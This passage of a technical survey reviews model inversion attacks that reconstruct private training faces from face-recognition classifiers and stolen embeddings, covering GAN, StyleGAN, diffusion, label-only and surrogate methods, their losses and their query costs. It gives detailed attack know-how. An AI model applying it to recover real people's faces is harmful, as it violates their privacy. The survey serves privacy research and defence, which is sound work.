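PLG-MI, the method of Yuan and colleagues, sorts the public photographs by class before training. For each employee, the attacker ranks all the public photographs by the score the target gives them for that employee, and labels the top $n$ with the employee's number. These are called pseudo-labels because none of the photographs shows an employee, but they still indicate roughly what the employee looks like. If the employee is a young white man with blond hair, most of the photographs with his label will show white people with blond hair.

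The attacker then trains a conditional GAN, whose generator $G(z, y)$ takes a label $y$ as well as a latent vector. Its loss includes the target's classification of each generated face, after random cropping, rotation and changes of colour. To reconstruct employee 412, the attacker fixes $y = 412$ and searches over $z$ alone. Both stages use the max-margin loss,

$$L = -o_c + \max_{j \neq c} o_j,$$

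where $o_c$ is the logit of the intended person and the second term is the highest logit among everyone else. Its slope with respect to $o_c$ stays at −1 throughout the search, and the second term also pushes down the closest rival.

PLG-MI reached 97% on VGG16 and at least 99% on the other two networks. It also did better than KED-MI with unfamiliar public data. With a generator trained on FFHQ, PLG-MI scored 89% on VGG16 and 95% on face.evoLVe, while KED-MI scored 34% and 47%.

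PLG-MI needs the target's gradients to train the generator and to search it. Many devices store a network's weights as 8-bit integers to save memory, and the rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports that this blocked PLG-MI's gradients on classifiers of palm images. An attacker could still produce the pseudo-labels, which need only the target's scores.

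An earlier attack used the target model itself as the discriminator. In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Pérez-Cruz considered several parties who jointly train a model without sharing their data. Each party trains the model on its own records and passes on only the changes to the weights. A malicious participant wants to know what another participant's class looks like. In each round, the attacker holds the current shared model fixed and trains a generator until the model assigns the generated images to the victim's class. The attacker then labels those images as a different class and trains the shared model on them. In the next update, the victim has to train the model to tell the real images from the fakes, so the update contains more detail about the real ones, and the attacker's generator improves in the next round.

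This attacker needs no public data and can influence the target model during training. The generator still learns only what makes the classifier predict a given class, so this is class-level reconstruction.

PPDG-MI (2024) also improves the generator in rounds, but it attacks a model that has already been trained. Peng and colleagues describe an attacker who runs an ordinary attack, then fine-tunes the generator on the reconstructed images so that it produces faces closer to the private ones. The attacker can then search again with the improved generator. The gain presumably depends on the quality of the first reconstructions, because fine-tuning on images that score well on the target model without resembling the private faces would make the generator produce more of them.

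### Using a ready-made generator

Training a GAN for each target is slow and ties the generator to that target. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf et al., 2022) instead used publicly available StyleGAN2 generators and attacked many networks with the same one.

StyleGAN2 has two parts. A mapping network turns the random vector $z$ into a second vector $w$, and a synthesis network turns $w$ into an image. The designers of StyleGAN added the mapping because features are less entangled in $w$ than in $z$, so a change to hair colour, for example, is less likely to alter the jaw too. Struppek and colleagues therefore search over $w$. For each person, the attack works as follows:

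1. Draw about 2,000 random vectors, generate a face from each, and run the face and its mirror image through the target. Keep the 200 vectors with the highest average score for that person.
2. At each step of the search, crop each face to the area that the target's training photographs show, take a random crop of the result and resize it. Then compute the loss on the target's output and adjust $w$.
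3. At the end, make 100 random crops of each of the 200 faces, using stronger crops than during the search, and average the target's scores over them. Keep the 50 faces with the highest averages.

The attack ends with a selection step because the target gives nearly every finished face a score close to 1, including some that look nothing like the person. Struppek and colleagues show three such faces whose scores fell from close to 1 to close to 0 on average after random crops. They reasoned that a face with the person's real features should keep a high score after cropping, while one that exploits a quirk of the network should not. The attacker can select faces by their scores after cropping, without any photograph of the person.

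For the search, Struppek and colleagues replaced the identity loss, which most papers call cross-entropy, because its fading slope leaves the final face heavily dependent on the random starting point. Their replacement, the Poincaré loss, measures distance in a curved space inside a ball of radius 1, where distances grow without limit towards the edge:

$$L = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u - v\|^2}{(1 - \|u\|^2)(1 - \|v\|^2)}\right).$$

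Here $u$ is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and $v$ is the desired result, a list with 0.9999 for the intended person and 0 for everyone else. (With 1 in place of 0.9999, $v$ would lie exactly on the edge and the loss would be infinite.)

For example, suppose the logits of the other 999 employees are each 1 or −1, and the search has raised the logit of employee 412 from 1 to 15. Her probability has risen from about 0.002 to 0.9995, and the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to her logit has shrunk from about −1 to −0.0005. But 15 is only about 1.5% of the sum of absolute logits, 1,014, so $u$ is still far from $v$. The slope of the Poincaré loss is about −0.002 at both points. This slope is small but steady, so the attacker can compensate by taking larger steps.

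Struppek and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time to see how much each contributed. They attacked a ResNeSt-101 trained on FaceScrub, using a generator trained on FFHQ.

| Change to the attack | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Random crops left out of the search | 92% |
| Starting vectors chosen at random | 90% |
| No crop to match the target's photographs | 84% |
| No final selection | 80% |
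| Discriminator loss added | 79% |
| Cross-entropy in place of the Poincaré loss | 76% |

The discriminator loss is similar to the prior loss that Zhang and colleagues used to keep faces realistic. Here it lowered accuracy by 15 points, probably because it pulls the faces back towards the public photographs, as Struppek and colleagues had expected. Unlike the other gains, the gain from the final selection comes only from discarding the worst faces.

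The attack took about five minutes on one graphics processor to produce 200 faces. Struppek and colleagues also used a generator trained on close-ups of dogs to attack networks that recognise dog breeds, and reached 92% to 95%.

Mirror, another attack from 2022, also uses a StyleGAN trained on public data and chooses its starting points using the target model's scores. Mirror works without access to the target's weights, according to *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023).

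### Searching inside the generator

A ready-made generator may not be able to produce a close likeness of employee 412 from any $w$. *A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with IF-GMI, a method that changes the generator's intermediate results as well as its input.

The synthesis network is a series of blocks. The attacker first searches over $w$, much as in Plug & Play, and runs the best vector through the first block, which outputs a large array of numbers. The attacker then adjusts this array and $w$ together to lower the loss, using the remaining blocks to turn them into a face. Next, the attacker passes the adjusted array and $w$ through the second block and repeats the procedure on its output. In one typical case, Qiu and colleagues did this at three points in the network. An array inside the network has far more numbers than $w$, so the search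 can reach faces that no value of $w$ produces.

The extra freedom could also bring back the meaningless patterns that the pixel search produced. Qiu and colleagues therefore limit how far each array may move from its starting values, measured by the sum of the absolute changes. In their test on a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA, this limit made almost no difference (94.7% with it and 94.5% without), while searching only over $w$ gave 80%. Early blocks control pose and face shape and later blocks control details, so stopping after a few blocks may prevent most of these patterns even without the limit.

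Their way of choosing where to stop is less realistic. They ran trial attacks on ten classes and picked the depth with the highest accuracy, but they measured accuracy with an evaluator trained on the private photographs, which a real attacker would not have.

### Recovering a distribution of faces

People look different from one photograph to the next, and an attacker who wants to pass as someone in a series of images may need that variety. KED-MI's bell curve is meant to provide it. But *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) points out that KED-MI's loss is an average over the faces drawn from the curve, which is lowest when every draw gives the single best face. In theory, the search should therefore shrink the curve's spread to zero.

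Wang and colleagues started from what the attacker wants, the distribution $p(x \mid y)$ of images of person $y$. By Bayes' rule, the distance from any candidate distribution $q$ to it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(x \mid y)) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[-\log p(y \mid x)] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(x)) + \log p(y).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the attacker can ignore it. The first term is low when the images drawn from $q$ show the right person, and the second is low when they are distributed like faces in general. The attacker doesn't know either $p(y \mid x)$ or $p(x)$ for the private data, so the target's probability $p_T$ stands in for the first and a generator trained on public data for the second. This gives the objective

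$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}[-\log p_T(y \mid G(z))] + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(q(z) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)).$$

The KL term grows without limit as the spread of $q$ goes to zero, which prevents the collapse. The weight $\gamma$ allows for imperfections in both substitutes and controls the trade-off between accuracy and variety. The best $q$ is proportional to the generator's own distribution multiplied by $p_T(y \mid G(z))^{1/\gamma}$. Suppose that two faces are equally common among the generator's outputs, and the target model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for $y$. With $\gamma = 1$, the attacker's distribution produces the first face three times as often as the second. The ratio is about 59,000 with $\gamma = 0.1$ and only 1.1 with $\gamma = 10$.

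Wang and colleagues used a StyleGAN with a separate latent vector for each layer, and represented $q$ either by a bell curve or by a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a bell curve into a more complicated distribution. The search changed the vectors for the early layers most, and these layers have the most influence on the shape of the face.

Against a ResNet trained on CelebA, the flow version reached 58% accuracy with $\gamma = 0$, 55% with $\gamma = 0.001$ and 39% with $\gamma = 0.1$. Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the variety in each person's real photographs the generated faces covered. This score (higher is better) rose from 0.54 to 0.56 to 0.59, so the KL term added little variety here and reduced accuracy. The choice of generator mattered more. With a simpler GAN and $\gamma = 0$, accuracy was only 33% and the variety score was 0.19, close to the collapse that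 the theory predicts. With $\gamma = 0.001$, they rose to 37% and 0.34.

The attacker has to fit $q$ separately for each person. Struppek and colleagues found that this took about 35 minutes when $q$ was a Gaussian and two hours when it was a normalizing flow.

### Diffusion models as the generator

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to its training images. In *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) used one for white-box attacks on classifiers. They had noticed that in GAN attacks such as PLG-MI, the faces look worse as the search goes on, because the latent vectors drift away from those the generator was trained on.

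Diff-MI, by Li and colleagues, trains the diffusion model on public photographs with PLG-MI's pseudo-labels. It then generates faces, runs them through the target and fine-tunes the model to raise the target's score for the intended label. Fine-tuning every layer ruined the model, which still has to predict noise correctly, so Li and colleagues changed only the part that processes the label and five layers in the middle of the network.

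The reconstruction then works on the pixels directly. The attacker starts from an image $x_0$ of pure noise and adjusts it to lower

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y_c, t)\right\|^2 + L_{\text{cls}}(T(x_0), y_c), \qquad x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon.$$

In each step the attacker adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the current image to get $x_t$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model $\epsilon_\theta$ then predicts the noise, given the label $y_c$ of the intended person. It predicts well only when the current image resembles the faces it learned for that label, so the first term measures realism. The second term, the only one in the 2015 pixel search, is a classification loss on the target's output. The diffusion model penalizes images that don't look like faces, whereas a GAN confines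 the search to a small set of images.

On CelebA, Diff-MI reached 93% to 97% accuracy against the three usual networks, slightly below PLG-MI's 97% to nearly 100% in the same tests. Its images were closer to the private ones. Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, fell by about 20% on average. Li and colleagues argue that image quality matters more than a few points of accuracy once an attack recovers the right person, and they say participants in their user study preferred the more faithful images.

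Diff-MI still needs a new model for each target. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) had already used a conditional diffusion model against targets that reveal only a label. *DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the diffusion attack closest to Plug & Play, but it targets face-recognition systems that store an embedding, a list of numbers computed from a photograph, for each enrolled person. To check an identity, the system compares the stored embedding with one from a new photograph. Given a stolen embedding and access to the recogniser, the attacker searches for a face whose embedding matches. The person need not appear in the recogniser's training data, so this attack reveals what is in the stored embedding, not what the model learned from its training set.

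DiffMI uses one ready-made diffusion model for every person and every recogniser. The latent vector is the starting noise, which has as many numbers as the image itself (196,608 for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels). The model produces faces only if those numbers look like random noise, and careless changes to them cause halos and patchy skin. The attacker therefore prepares 1,000 starting points that pass a statistical test for randomness and produce a detectable face, and selects the three whose faces best match the stolen embedding. The attacker then adjusts these in small steps until the match is as close as the best match between two real photographs of the same person.

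The reconstructions matched other photographs of the same person in 75% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the recogniser and dataset. These averages are generous because they include the attacked recogniser along with three others. In the lowest case, an attack on the FaceNet recogniser, the average falls from 75% to 66% without the attacked recogniser. Ten volunteers picked the right person out of three about 80% of the time.

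GANs were still the standard generators for model inversion attacks on classifiers in 2026. That year, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* credited them with making inversion of deep networks possible.

### Different public data and different set-ups

Accuracy scores for these attacks can't be compared across different set-ups. Li and colleagues ran Plug & Play against ResNet-152 networks trained on CelebA, with FFHQ as the public data, and got 23% on images of 64 by 64 pixels and 77% on images of 224 by 224. The ranking of attacks can also change with the set-up. KED-MI easily beat Zhang and colleagues' attack on CelebA, but when Struppek and colleagues ran both against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, KED-MI reached 6% and Zhang and colleagues' attack 13%. The number of images scored matters too. Li and colleagues scored five reconstructions for each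 person, whereas Struppek and colleagues scored the best 50 of 200.

How the public data is prepared can affect an attack's accuracy as much as the choice of method. Using FaceScrub photographs as public data and a VGG16 trained on CelebA as the target, Yuan and colleagues measured an attack accuracy of 55% for PLG-MI and 5% for KED-MI. Li and colleagues measured 83% and 39% for the same attacks on the same kind of target. They used a cleaned version of FaceScrub with aligned faces, which may explain much of the gap.

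Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. Qiu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub's 530 people. They used generators trained either on FFHQ's 70,000 photographs or on MetFaces, which contains 1,336 faces from works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Random guessing among the 530 people would be right about 0.2% of the time.

| Attack | Generator trained on photographs (FFHQ) | Generator trained on art (MetFaces) |
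|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 13% | 4% |
| KED-MI | 13% | 0.3% |
| PLG-MI | 76% | 44% |
| Plug & Play | 96% | 63% |
| IF-GMI | 98% | 95% |

The generators of the first three attacks were built for 64 by 64 pixels, and Qiu and colleagues had to enlarge them, which may partly explain the low scores in those rows. Still, KED-MI's fall to the level of guessing suggests that using the target model to train the generator doesn't make up for unsuitable public data.

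With a generator trained only on art, IF-GMI lost three points and Plug & Play lost 33. Both use StyleGAN2 and the Poincaré loss and differ mainly in how they search inside the generator, so Plug & Play probably missed faces that the target had learned because the generator's output didn't include them. The gap was wider for a ResNet-152 trained on 1,000 people from CelebA, where Plug & Play reached 40% and IF-GMI 78% with the art-trained generator. Struppek and colleagues had found that Plug & Play with such a generator recovered some people's features but not others', which they attributed to the lack of variety in MetFaces, the art dataset.

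## Surrogate models for targets that only answer queries

Most of the attacks described so far need the target model's weights. An attacker who can only submit faces and read the model's answers can't compute its gradients. If the answers are only labels, the attacker also can't tell from them which of two faces labelled "employee 412" is the better match.

The attacker can search the latent space using only the target's answers, or use those answers to train a surrogate model and run a white-box attack on it. Either way, each query costs money. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of a commercial face-recognition service at $0.001 or more per call, so 100,000 queries about one person would cost at least $100. The provider might also notice a long run of similar faces and block the attacker.

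### Searching with the answers alone

The first label-only attack was BREP-MI, which Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) described in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*. It relies on the idea that a typical face of employee 412 lies deep inside the region of latent space that the target labels as hers, while an untypical one lies near the edge. One label says nothing about how close the edge is, but the labels of many points around a latent vector do. The attack works as follows:

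1. Generate faces from random latent vectors until the target labels one as employee 412.
2. Draw 32 random points on a sphere of radius 2 around that latent vector, generate a face from each, and ask the target for the labels.
3. If some faces come back as other people, move the latent vector away from those points and draw a new sphere. If the move takes the vector outside her region, undo it and draw again.
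4. If all 32 come back as employee 412, record the vector and multiply the radius by 1.3.
5. Stop after 1,000 steps at one radius without success, and keep the last recorded vector.

The direction of each move is

$$\hat{M}(z, R) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi(z + R u_n)\, u_n,$$

where $u_n$ is a random direction of length 1, $R$ is the radius, and $\Phi$ is 0 if the target labels the face as employee 412 and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the attacker tests four points: up, down, left and right. If only the left point, in direction $(-1, 0)$, comes back as someone else, the sum gives $(0.25, 0)$ and the vector moves right.

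Kahla and colleagues proved that for a linear target this direction approaches the true gradient as the radius grows. With curved boundaries, a sphere that is too large gives a worse estimate. Their CelebA experiment shows both effects. Attack accuracy rose from 23% for vectors that passed the test at radius 2 to 80% for those that passed at 12.6, then fell to 70% at 16.3, which only a fifth of identities reached. The attacker can't see where accuracy peaks without an evaluator, but few identities went past the peak, so the final accuracy was still 76%.

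KED-MI, which uses the target's weights, reached 82% on the same people, and Zhang and colleagues' original attack reached 32%. An attack that trains a network to turn class scores directly back into faces, without a GAN, reached less than 2%. The generator and search method therefore mattered more here than the kind of access.

Another way to search is reinforcement learning, which trains a network, the agent, to choose moves that earn a high reward. In RLB-MI (2023), the agent moves through the latent space, and the target's scores determine its reward. By Li and colleagues' count, the attack needs about 80,000 queries per person.

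*PPO-MI* (Shou, 2025) uses a different learning algorithm and a reward that depends only on labels. At each step the agent proposes a new latent vector, and the attack moves part of the way towards it. The agent earns 2 points if the current vector gives the right person, 2 if the proposed one does, and $8\beta$ if the two give different people, which encourages exploration. If $\beta$ is above 0.25, a pair with one vector on each side of the right person's boundary earns more than a pair inside it, so the agent may learn to stay near the boundary, which BREP-MI is designed to move away from.

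Shou reports 79.7% accuracy on CelebA, compared with 76.3% for RLB-MI. This lead is weak evidence that the attack is better, because Shou gives its budget as 20,000 queries in one place and 40,000 episodes in another, and in one comparison attributes to Mirror a score that Kahla and colleagues had measured for a different attack.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An early surrogate attack on deep networks was GAMIN, by Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther (2019). Their attacker has no public data and knows only the size of the target's inputs and outputs. The attacker trains a generator and a surrogate together, both from scratch. In each round the attacker sends the target 64 generated images and 64 images of random noise, then adjusts the surrogate to lower

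$$L_S = L_H(X_S, Y_S) - k\, L_H(X_G, Y_G).$$

$X_S$ are the noise images, $X_G$ the generated images, $Y_S$ and $Y_G$ the target's answers to them, and $L_H$ the cross-entropy between those answers and the surrogate's. The minus sign comes from a GAN design in which the discriminator opposes the generator. This loss rewards the surrogate for matching the target on noise and for disagreeing with it on generated images, although the weight $k$ starts at only 0.001. The attacker then freezes the surrogate and trains the generator to make images that the surrogate assigns to the chosen class.

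Aïvodji and colleagues attacked five classifiers of handwritten digits and asked 13 people to identify the digits in the generated images. For the simplest classifier, people were right 55% of the time. For the most complex, a convolutional network, they were right 21% of the time, even though the surrogate classified every generated image as the intended digit.

They also measured the surrogate's fidelity, which is 1 when its answers are identical to the target's. Against one target, fidelity was 0.74 in the attack on the digit 3, which all 13 people recognised, and 0.75 in the attack on the digit 1, which only 15% recognised. They concluded that high fidelity is necessary for an attack to succeed but doesn't guarantee it. One reason may be that they measured fidelity on random noise, which is a poor test of how similarly the two models treat digits. The attack took 320,000 queries per digit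 on average, or about six hours at 70 milliseconds each.

An attacker with public photographs can send them to the target as more useful queries and train a surrogate on the labels it returns. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, tried this on a face recogniser trained on CelebA. A white-box attack on the surrogate reached only 6%, or 10% after they evened out the classes. They attribute this to the class imbalance, since some of the private people resemble hardly anyone in the public photographs and the surrogate gets few examples of them.

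Their own method, LOKT, has the target label generated faces instead. It builds on a type of conditional GAN called an ACGAN, whose discriminator has an additional classifier that predicts the class of each image. The discriminator and classifier train together on

$$L_{D,C} = -\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{fake} \mid x_f)] - \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{real} \mid x_p)] - \mathbb{E}[\log P(c = \tilde{y} \mid x_f)], \qquad \tilde{y} = T(x_f).$$

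Here $x_p$ is a public photograph, $x_f$ is a generated face and $T(x_f)$ is the label the target gives it. The first two terms train the discriminator to tell real photographs from generated faces, and the third trains the classifier to copy the target. Suppose the attacker asks the generator for employee 412 and the target labels the resulting face as employee 87. An ordinary ACGAN would train its classifier to label the face 412, while LOKT trains it to label the face 87. The difference matters most early in training, when the generator rarely produces the person requested.

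The generator trains on a separate loss,

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{fake} \mid x_f)] - \mathbb{E}[\log P(c = y \mid x_f)],$$

which falls when the discriminator takes the face for real and the classifier assigns it to the requested class $y$. The gradient comes from the classifier, since the target's labels have none to give. As the generator improves, it produces faces of every class on request, which also fixes the imbalance. With the same white-box attack and a surrogate of the same architecture, accuracy rose from 10% to 42%.

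The classifier can serve directly as the surrogate. Alternatively, the attacker can generate 500,000 more faces, have the target label them, and use them to train either one separate network or three networks whose results the attack combines. Nguyen and colleagues ran PLG-MI on each surrogate, using LOKT's generator instead of PLG-MI's own. The table gives attack accuracy.

| Target, private data and public data | BREP-MI | LOKT, GAN's classifier | LOKT, one separate network | LOKT, three networks |
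|---|---|---|---|---|
| face.evoLVe, CelebA, CelebA | 74% | 81% | 93% | 94% |
| ResNet-152, CelebA, CelebA | 71% | 72% | 90% | 92% |
| face.evoLVe, CelebA, FFHQ | 43% | 43% | 59% | 62% |
| face.evoLVe, FaceScrub, FaceScrub | 40% | 46% | 53% | 59% |
| face.evoLVe, PubFig83, PubFig83 | 56% | 75% | 62% | 80% |

The three networks beat BREP-MI by 16 to 30 points in every set-up Nguyen and colleagues tried. The GAN's own classifier barely improved on BREP-MI in two of the five set-ups, which means much of the gain comes from the extra labelled faces and the separate networks.

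LOKT used about 12.7 million queries on CelebA, while BREP-MI used about 18 million. The costs build up differently. LOKT spends all its queries on training the surrogate, and attacking one more person is then free. BREP-MI starts again for each person. If Nguyen and colleagues attacked the same 300 people as Kahla and colleagues, BREP-MI cost about 60,000 queries each, and an attacker interested only in employee 412 would do far better with BREP-MI. (Kahla and colleagues put the cost at 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. BREP-MI's stopping rule alone takes 32,000, which may explain much of the difference.)

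### Why a surrogate trained on labels has useful scores

A white-box attack looks for the faces that the surrogate scores highest. LOKT's surrogate learned only from labels, so its scores might not resemble the target's. To check, Nguyen and colleagues took generated faces that the surrogate scored highly for a person and looked up the target's scores for them, which a real attacker couldn't do. Most of the target's scores were high and few were low.

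Nguyen and colleagues explain this with an earlier finding that networks fit simple, general patterns first and exceptions later. Among the generated faces that the target labels as employee 412, some look much alike and others look quite different. The target tends to give the typical faces high probabilities and the odd ones low probabilities. The surrogate is trained with the same label on all of them, but it learns the shared pattern first, so its scores for the typical faces rise sooner. Nguyen and colleagues saw this happen when they followed three people's faces through training. After 200 passes through the data, many of the typical faces had high scores and few of the odd ones did.

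If this explanation is right, the surrogate's scores contain information beyond the labels it learned from, because two networks trained on similar faces tend to classify the same ones easily. The explanation also suggests that the match could weaken if the surrogate trained long enough to fit the unusual faces. The check used faces from LOKT's own generator, which also supplied the surrogate's training data, so it doesn't show whether the match holds for other kinds of faces.

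### When most people get no generated faces

BREP-MI and LOKT both need the target to label at least one generated face as employee 412. This is easy when the target recognises 50 or 1,000 people. In *From Head to Tail*, Li and colleagues studied recognisers that anyone can download, which recognise between 2,622 and 10,575 people. They generated 20,000 faces with a GAN trained on CelebA and had a ResNet-50 that recognises 8,631 people label them. The ResNet-50 assigned no faces to 65.9% of those people and five or more to only 9%. The distribution was long-tailed, with a few people assigned a great many faces.

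Generating more faces hardly helped. With 40,000 faces, more than half the people still had none, because the new faces mostly went to people who already had plenty. A more powerful GAN also made little difference. A GAN trained on FFHQ, whose photographs are more varied, spread the faces more evenly, but the distribution was still uneven.

Li and colleagues' attack, SMILE, works with class scores, and these carry some information about people who never come first. A face that the target labels as employee 87 may have employee 412 in third place. The attacker generates only 2,500 faces, records the target's scores for each, and trains a surrogate to reproduce them. Four choices help to get the most out of so little data:

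- The surrogate starts as a face recogniser that someone else trained on other people, and the attacker retrains only its last two layers. In one test, retraining every layer left the surrogate able to identify 0.4% of private photographs, compared with 2.6% when only the final layer changed.
- The surrogate has three copies of those last layers and averages their predictions. A diversity term in the loss pushes the copies to differ, so that they make different mistakes.
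- The loss compares the surrogate's scores with the target's, and a small extra term rewards the surrogate for getting the target's top choice right.
- Each face gets a weight that depends on how common its top person is. The attacker counts how often that person appears in the target's top ten across all the faces, and sets the weight to $(1 - 0.9)/(1 - 0.9^{\text{count}+1})$. A face whose top person appears only once gets a weight of 0.53, and one whose top person appears 100 times gets 0.10.

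The attacker then runs the white-box version of Mirror on the surrogate and uses the result to start a short search on the target. This search needs no gradient because it repeatedly alters the best latent vector so far and keeps a change only if the target's score improves. Li and colleagues counted the queries as follows.

| Attack | Queries to set up | Queries per person | Total for one person | Total for 50 people |
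|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLB-MI | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Mirror, black-box version | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 1,100,000 |
| SMILE | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 52,500 |

At $0.001 per query, SMILE would cost $3.50 for one person, compared with $80 for RLB-MI and $120 for Mirror. Its attack accuracy was usually as good as theirs or better. The next table gives results with an Inception network as the surrogate throughout. It includes Plug & Play, which has access to the target's weights, as an upper bound.

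| Target and number of people it knows | Public data | Mirror, black-box | RLB-MI | SMILE | Plug & Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 2,622 | CelebA | 59% | 71% | 71% | 98% |
| VGG16, 2,622 | FFHQ | 59% | 67% | 81% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, 8,631 | CelebA | 24% | 43% | 44% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, 8,631 | FFHQ | 45% | 63% | 69% | 98% |
| SphereFace, 10,575 | CelebA | 16% | 0% | 39% | 57% |
| SphereFace, 10,575 | FFHQ | 22% | 16% | 48% | 59% |

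Li and colleagues attacked about 50 people per target, so one person changes the score by about two points and SMILE's one-point lead in the third row is not meaningful. RLB-MI's scores may be too high, because they found that some of its results were badly distorted faces that the evaluator still accepted. The gap to Plug & Play remains wide for the ResNet-50, so an attacker who sees only the target's scores still does much worse than one who has its weights.

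When the target model returns only labels, SMILE can't attack a chosen person who is never the model's top prediction. For that case, Li and colleagues suggest trying to expose as many people as possible with few queries. Some people are easier to expose whichever generator the attacker uses. Li and colleagues took 2,500 faces from each of the CelebA and FFHQ generators and, for each generator, listed the 300 people to whom the target model assigned the most faces. The two lists shared 47 people, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

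### Doing without public data or without queries

In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replaced public data with pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Their attacker knows the names of the target's classes, such as "frog" or "truck", generates pictures of each, and discards any that the target labels differently. The attacker then adds increasing noise to one picture per class until the target's label changes, and keeps the noisy versions from before the change, which show where the boundary between classes lies. After removing outliers, the attacker trains a copy of the target on the remaining pictures.

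The copy gave the same label as the target on 98% of handwritten digits, 84% of pictures in CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and 89% of pictures of skin lesions. A copy with the target's architecture, trained on the target's training data, agreed on 99%, 89% and 93%. In a separate test, agreement on CIFAR-10 fell from 81% to 68% without the noisy pictures.

This attack still queries the target, and it works only for classes that a public generator can draw from a name. Stable Diffusion, for example, cannot draw a particular employee from an ID number. Unlike the attacks above, its inversion stage reconstructs pictures that people submitted to the target rather than the target's training pictures. Ye and colleagues train a network that takes a list of class scores and outputs the picture that produced them. When the target gives only labels, the attacker picks one of the generated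 pictures for each class, and that picture contains nothing from the private data.

*Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no queries. It exploits dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one that trains a model to similar accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the distilled set might have 10,000 pictures instead of 50,000. Recent distillation methods choose the pictures so that a network trained on them goes through nearly the same sequence of weights as one trained on the real data. Anyone who downloads the set can therefore train a copy of the owner's model without querying it. Some researchers had expected that releasing distilled pictures would protect the originals, since the distilled ones can look like noise.

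To find out which distillation method and network the owner used, the attacker first distils other datasets with every combination of five methods and four networks, trains a model on each result and records how the error falls over time. A classifier trained on these curves picked the right combination out of 20 more than 75% of the time in most cases. The attacker then trains a diffusion model on auxiliary data, with one loss that rewards pictures the copy assigns to the intended class and another that rewards pictures consistent with how the copy's weights changed during training.

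On CIFAR-10, attack accuracy ranged from 77% to 95%. In a test of the two losses, accuracy was 47% with neither, 91% with the classification loss alone and 94% with both. The copy therefore accounted for about half of the final accuracy, and the auxiliary data for the rest.

Chen and colleagues' inversion results don't depend on the copy having similar weights to the owner's model, although they describe it that way, and such a match would turn a black box into a white box. They always used a ResNet-18 for the copy, and it worked about equally well when the owner had distilled the data with a different network, whose weights it couldn't match. Their auxiliary data were also unusually good, covering the same ten classes and including the fifth of the original training set that they had held back from distillation. An attacker targeting employee 412 would seldom have comparable data.

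### What a surrogate says about the original

A surrogate copies the target's behaviour on the inputs the attacker queried, but may disagree with it elsewhere. Suppose the latent space is a line, and the target labels faces generated from points between 1 and 4 as employee 412 and those from points beyond 4 as employee 87. The attacker queries the points 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, and gets "someone else" for the first two and employee 412 for the others. A simple surrogate puts the boundary near 1 and gives employee 412 a probability that keeps rising to the right. It agrees with the target on every query, and almost everywhere between 0 and 2. But a white-box search on the surrogate will move right along the line to increase that probability, and once it passes 4, it will generate faces that the target labels as employee 87.

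A generator reduces this risk if the attacker uses it both to make the queries and to limit the search. In LOKT the same generator does both, so the search mostly covers faces like those the target has labelled. SMILE keeps each latent value within one standard deviation of the average when it searches the surrogate, and within 1.7 when it searches the real target. The attacker can also check each finished face with one query to the target, which catches results like the one at 6.

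For the same reason, a figure for how well a surrogate matches its target means little unless we know which images were used to measure it. Ye and colleagues measured agreement on ordinary test pictures, while Aïvodji and colleagues used noise. Li and colleagues used a harder test, the share of private photographs their surrogates could identify, which ranged from 3% to 45% depending on the target, the generator and the number of faces. Even a poor copy can be useful, however. A surrogate that identified only 3% of the private photographs gave SMILE starting points from which it reached 39% accuracy, because the surrogate only had to start the search in roughly the right direction and the target's own scores guided it from there.

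A surrogate is much less useful for finding out whether the target memorised a particular photograph. If the target responds unusually to one picture of employee 412, a surrogate trained on generated faces will learn that response only if some of those faces come close to the picture. It mainly learns her general appearance, so inversion through a surrogate is better evidence of class-level than of sample-level leakage.

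## Testing whether a generator was trained on a given example

The owner may release a generator instead of a classifier. Suppose a hospital trains one on its patients' chest X-rays and publishes it so that researchers can generate artificial X-rays without seeing real ones. An attacker who has one patient's X-ray can test whether the hospital used it in training, and a positive result would reveal that she was a patient there.

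Testing whether a generator was trained on a given example is called membership inference. It usually doesn't recover an image, but it is relevant to model inversion because it shows whether the generator has retained information about individual training examples. If a generator responds to its training X-rays exactly as it responds to other X-rays from the same hospital, an attacker cannot extract particular training X-rays from it.

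### Latent recovery

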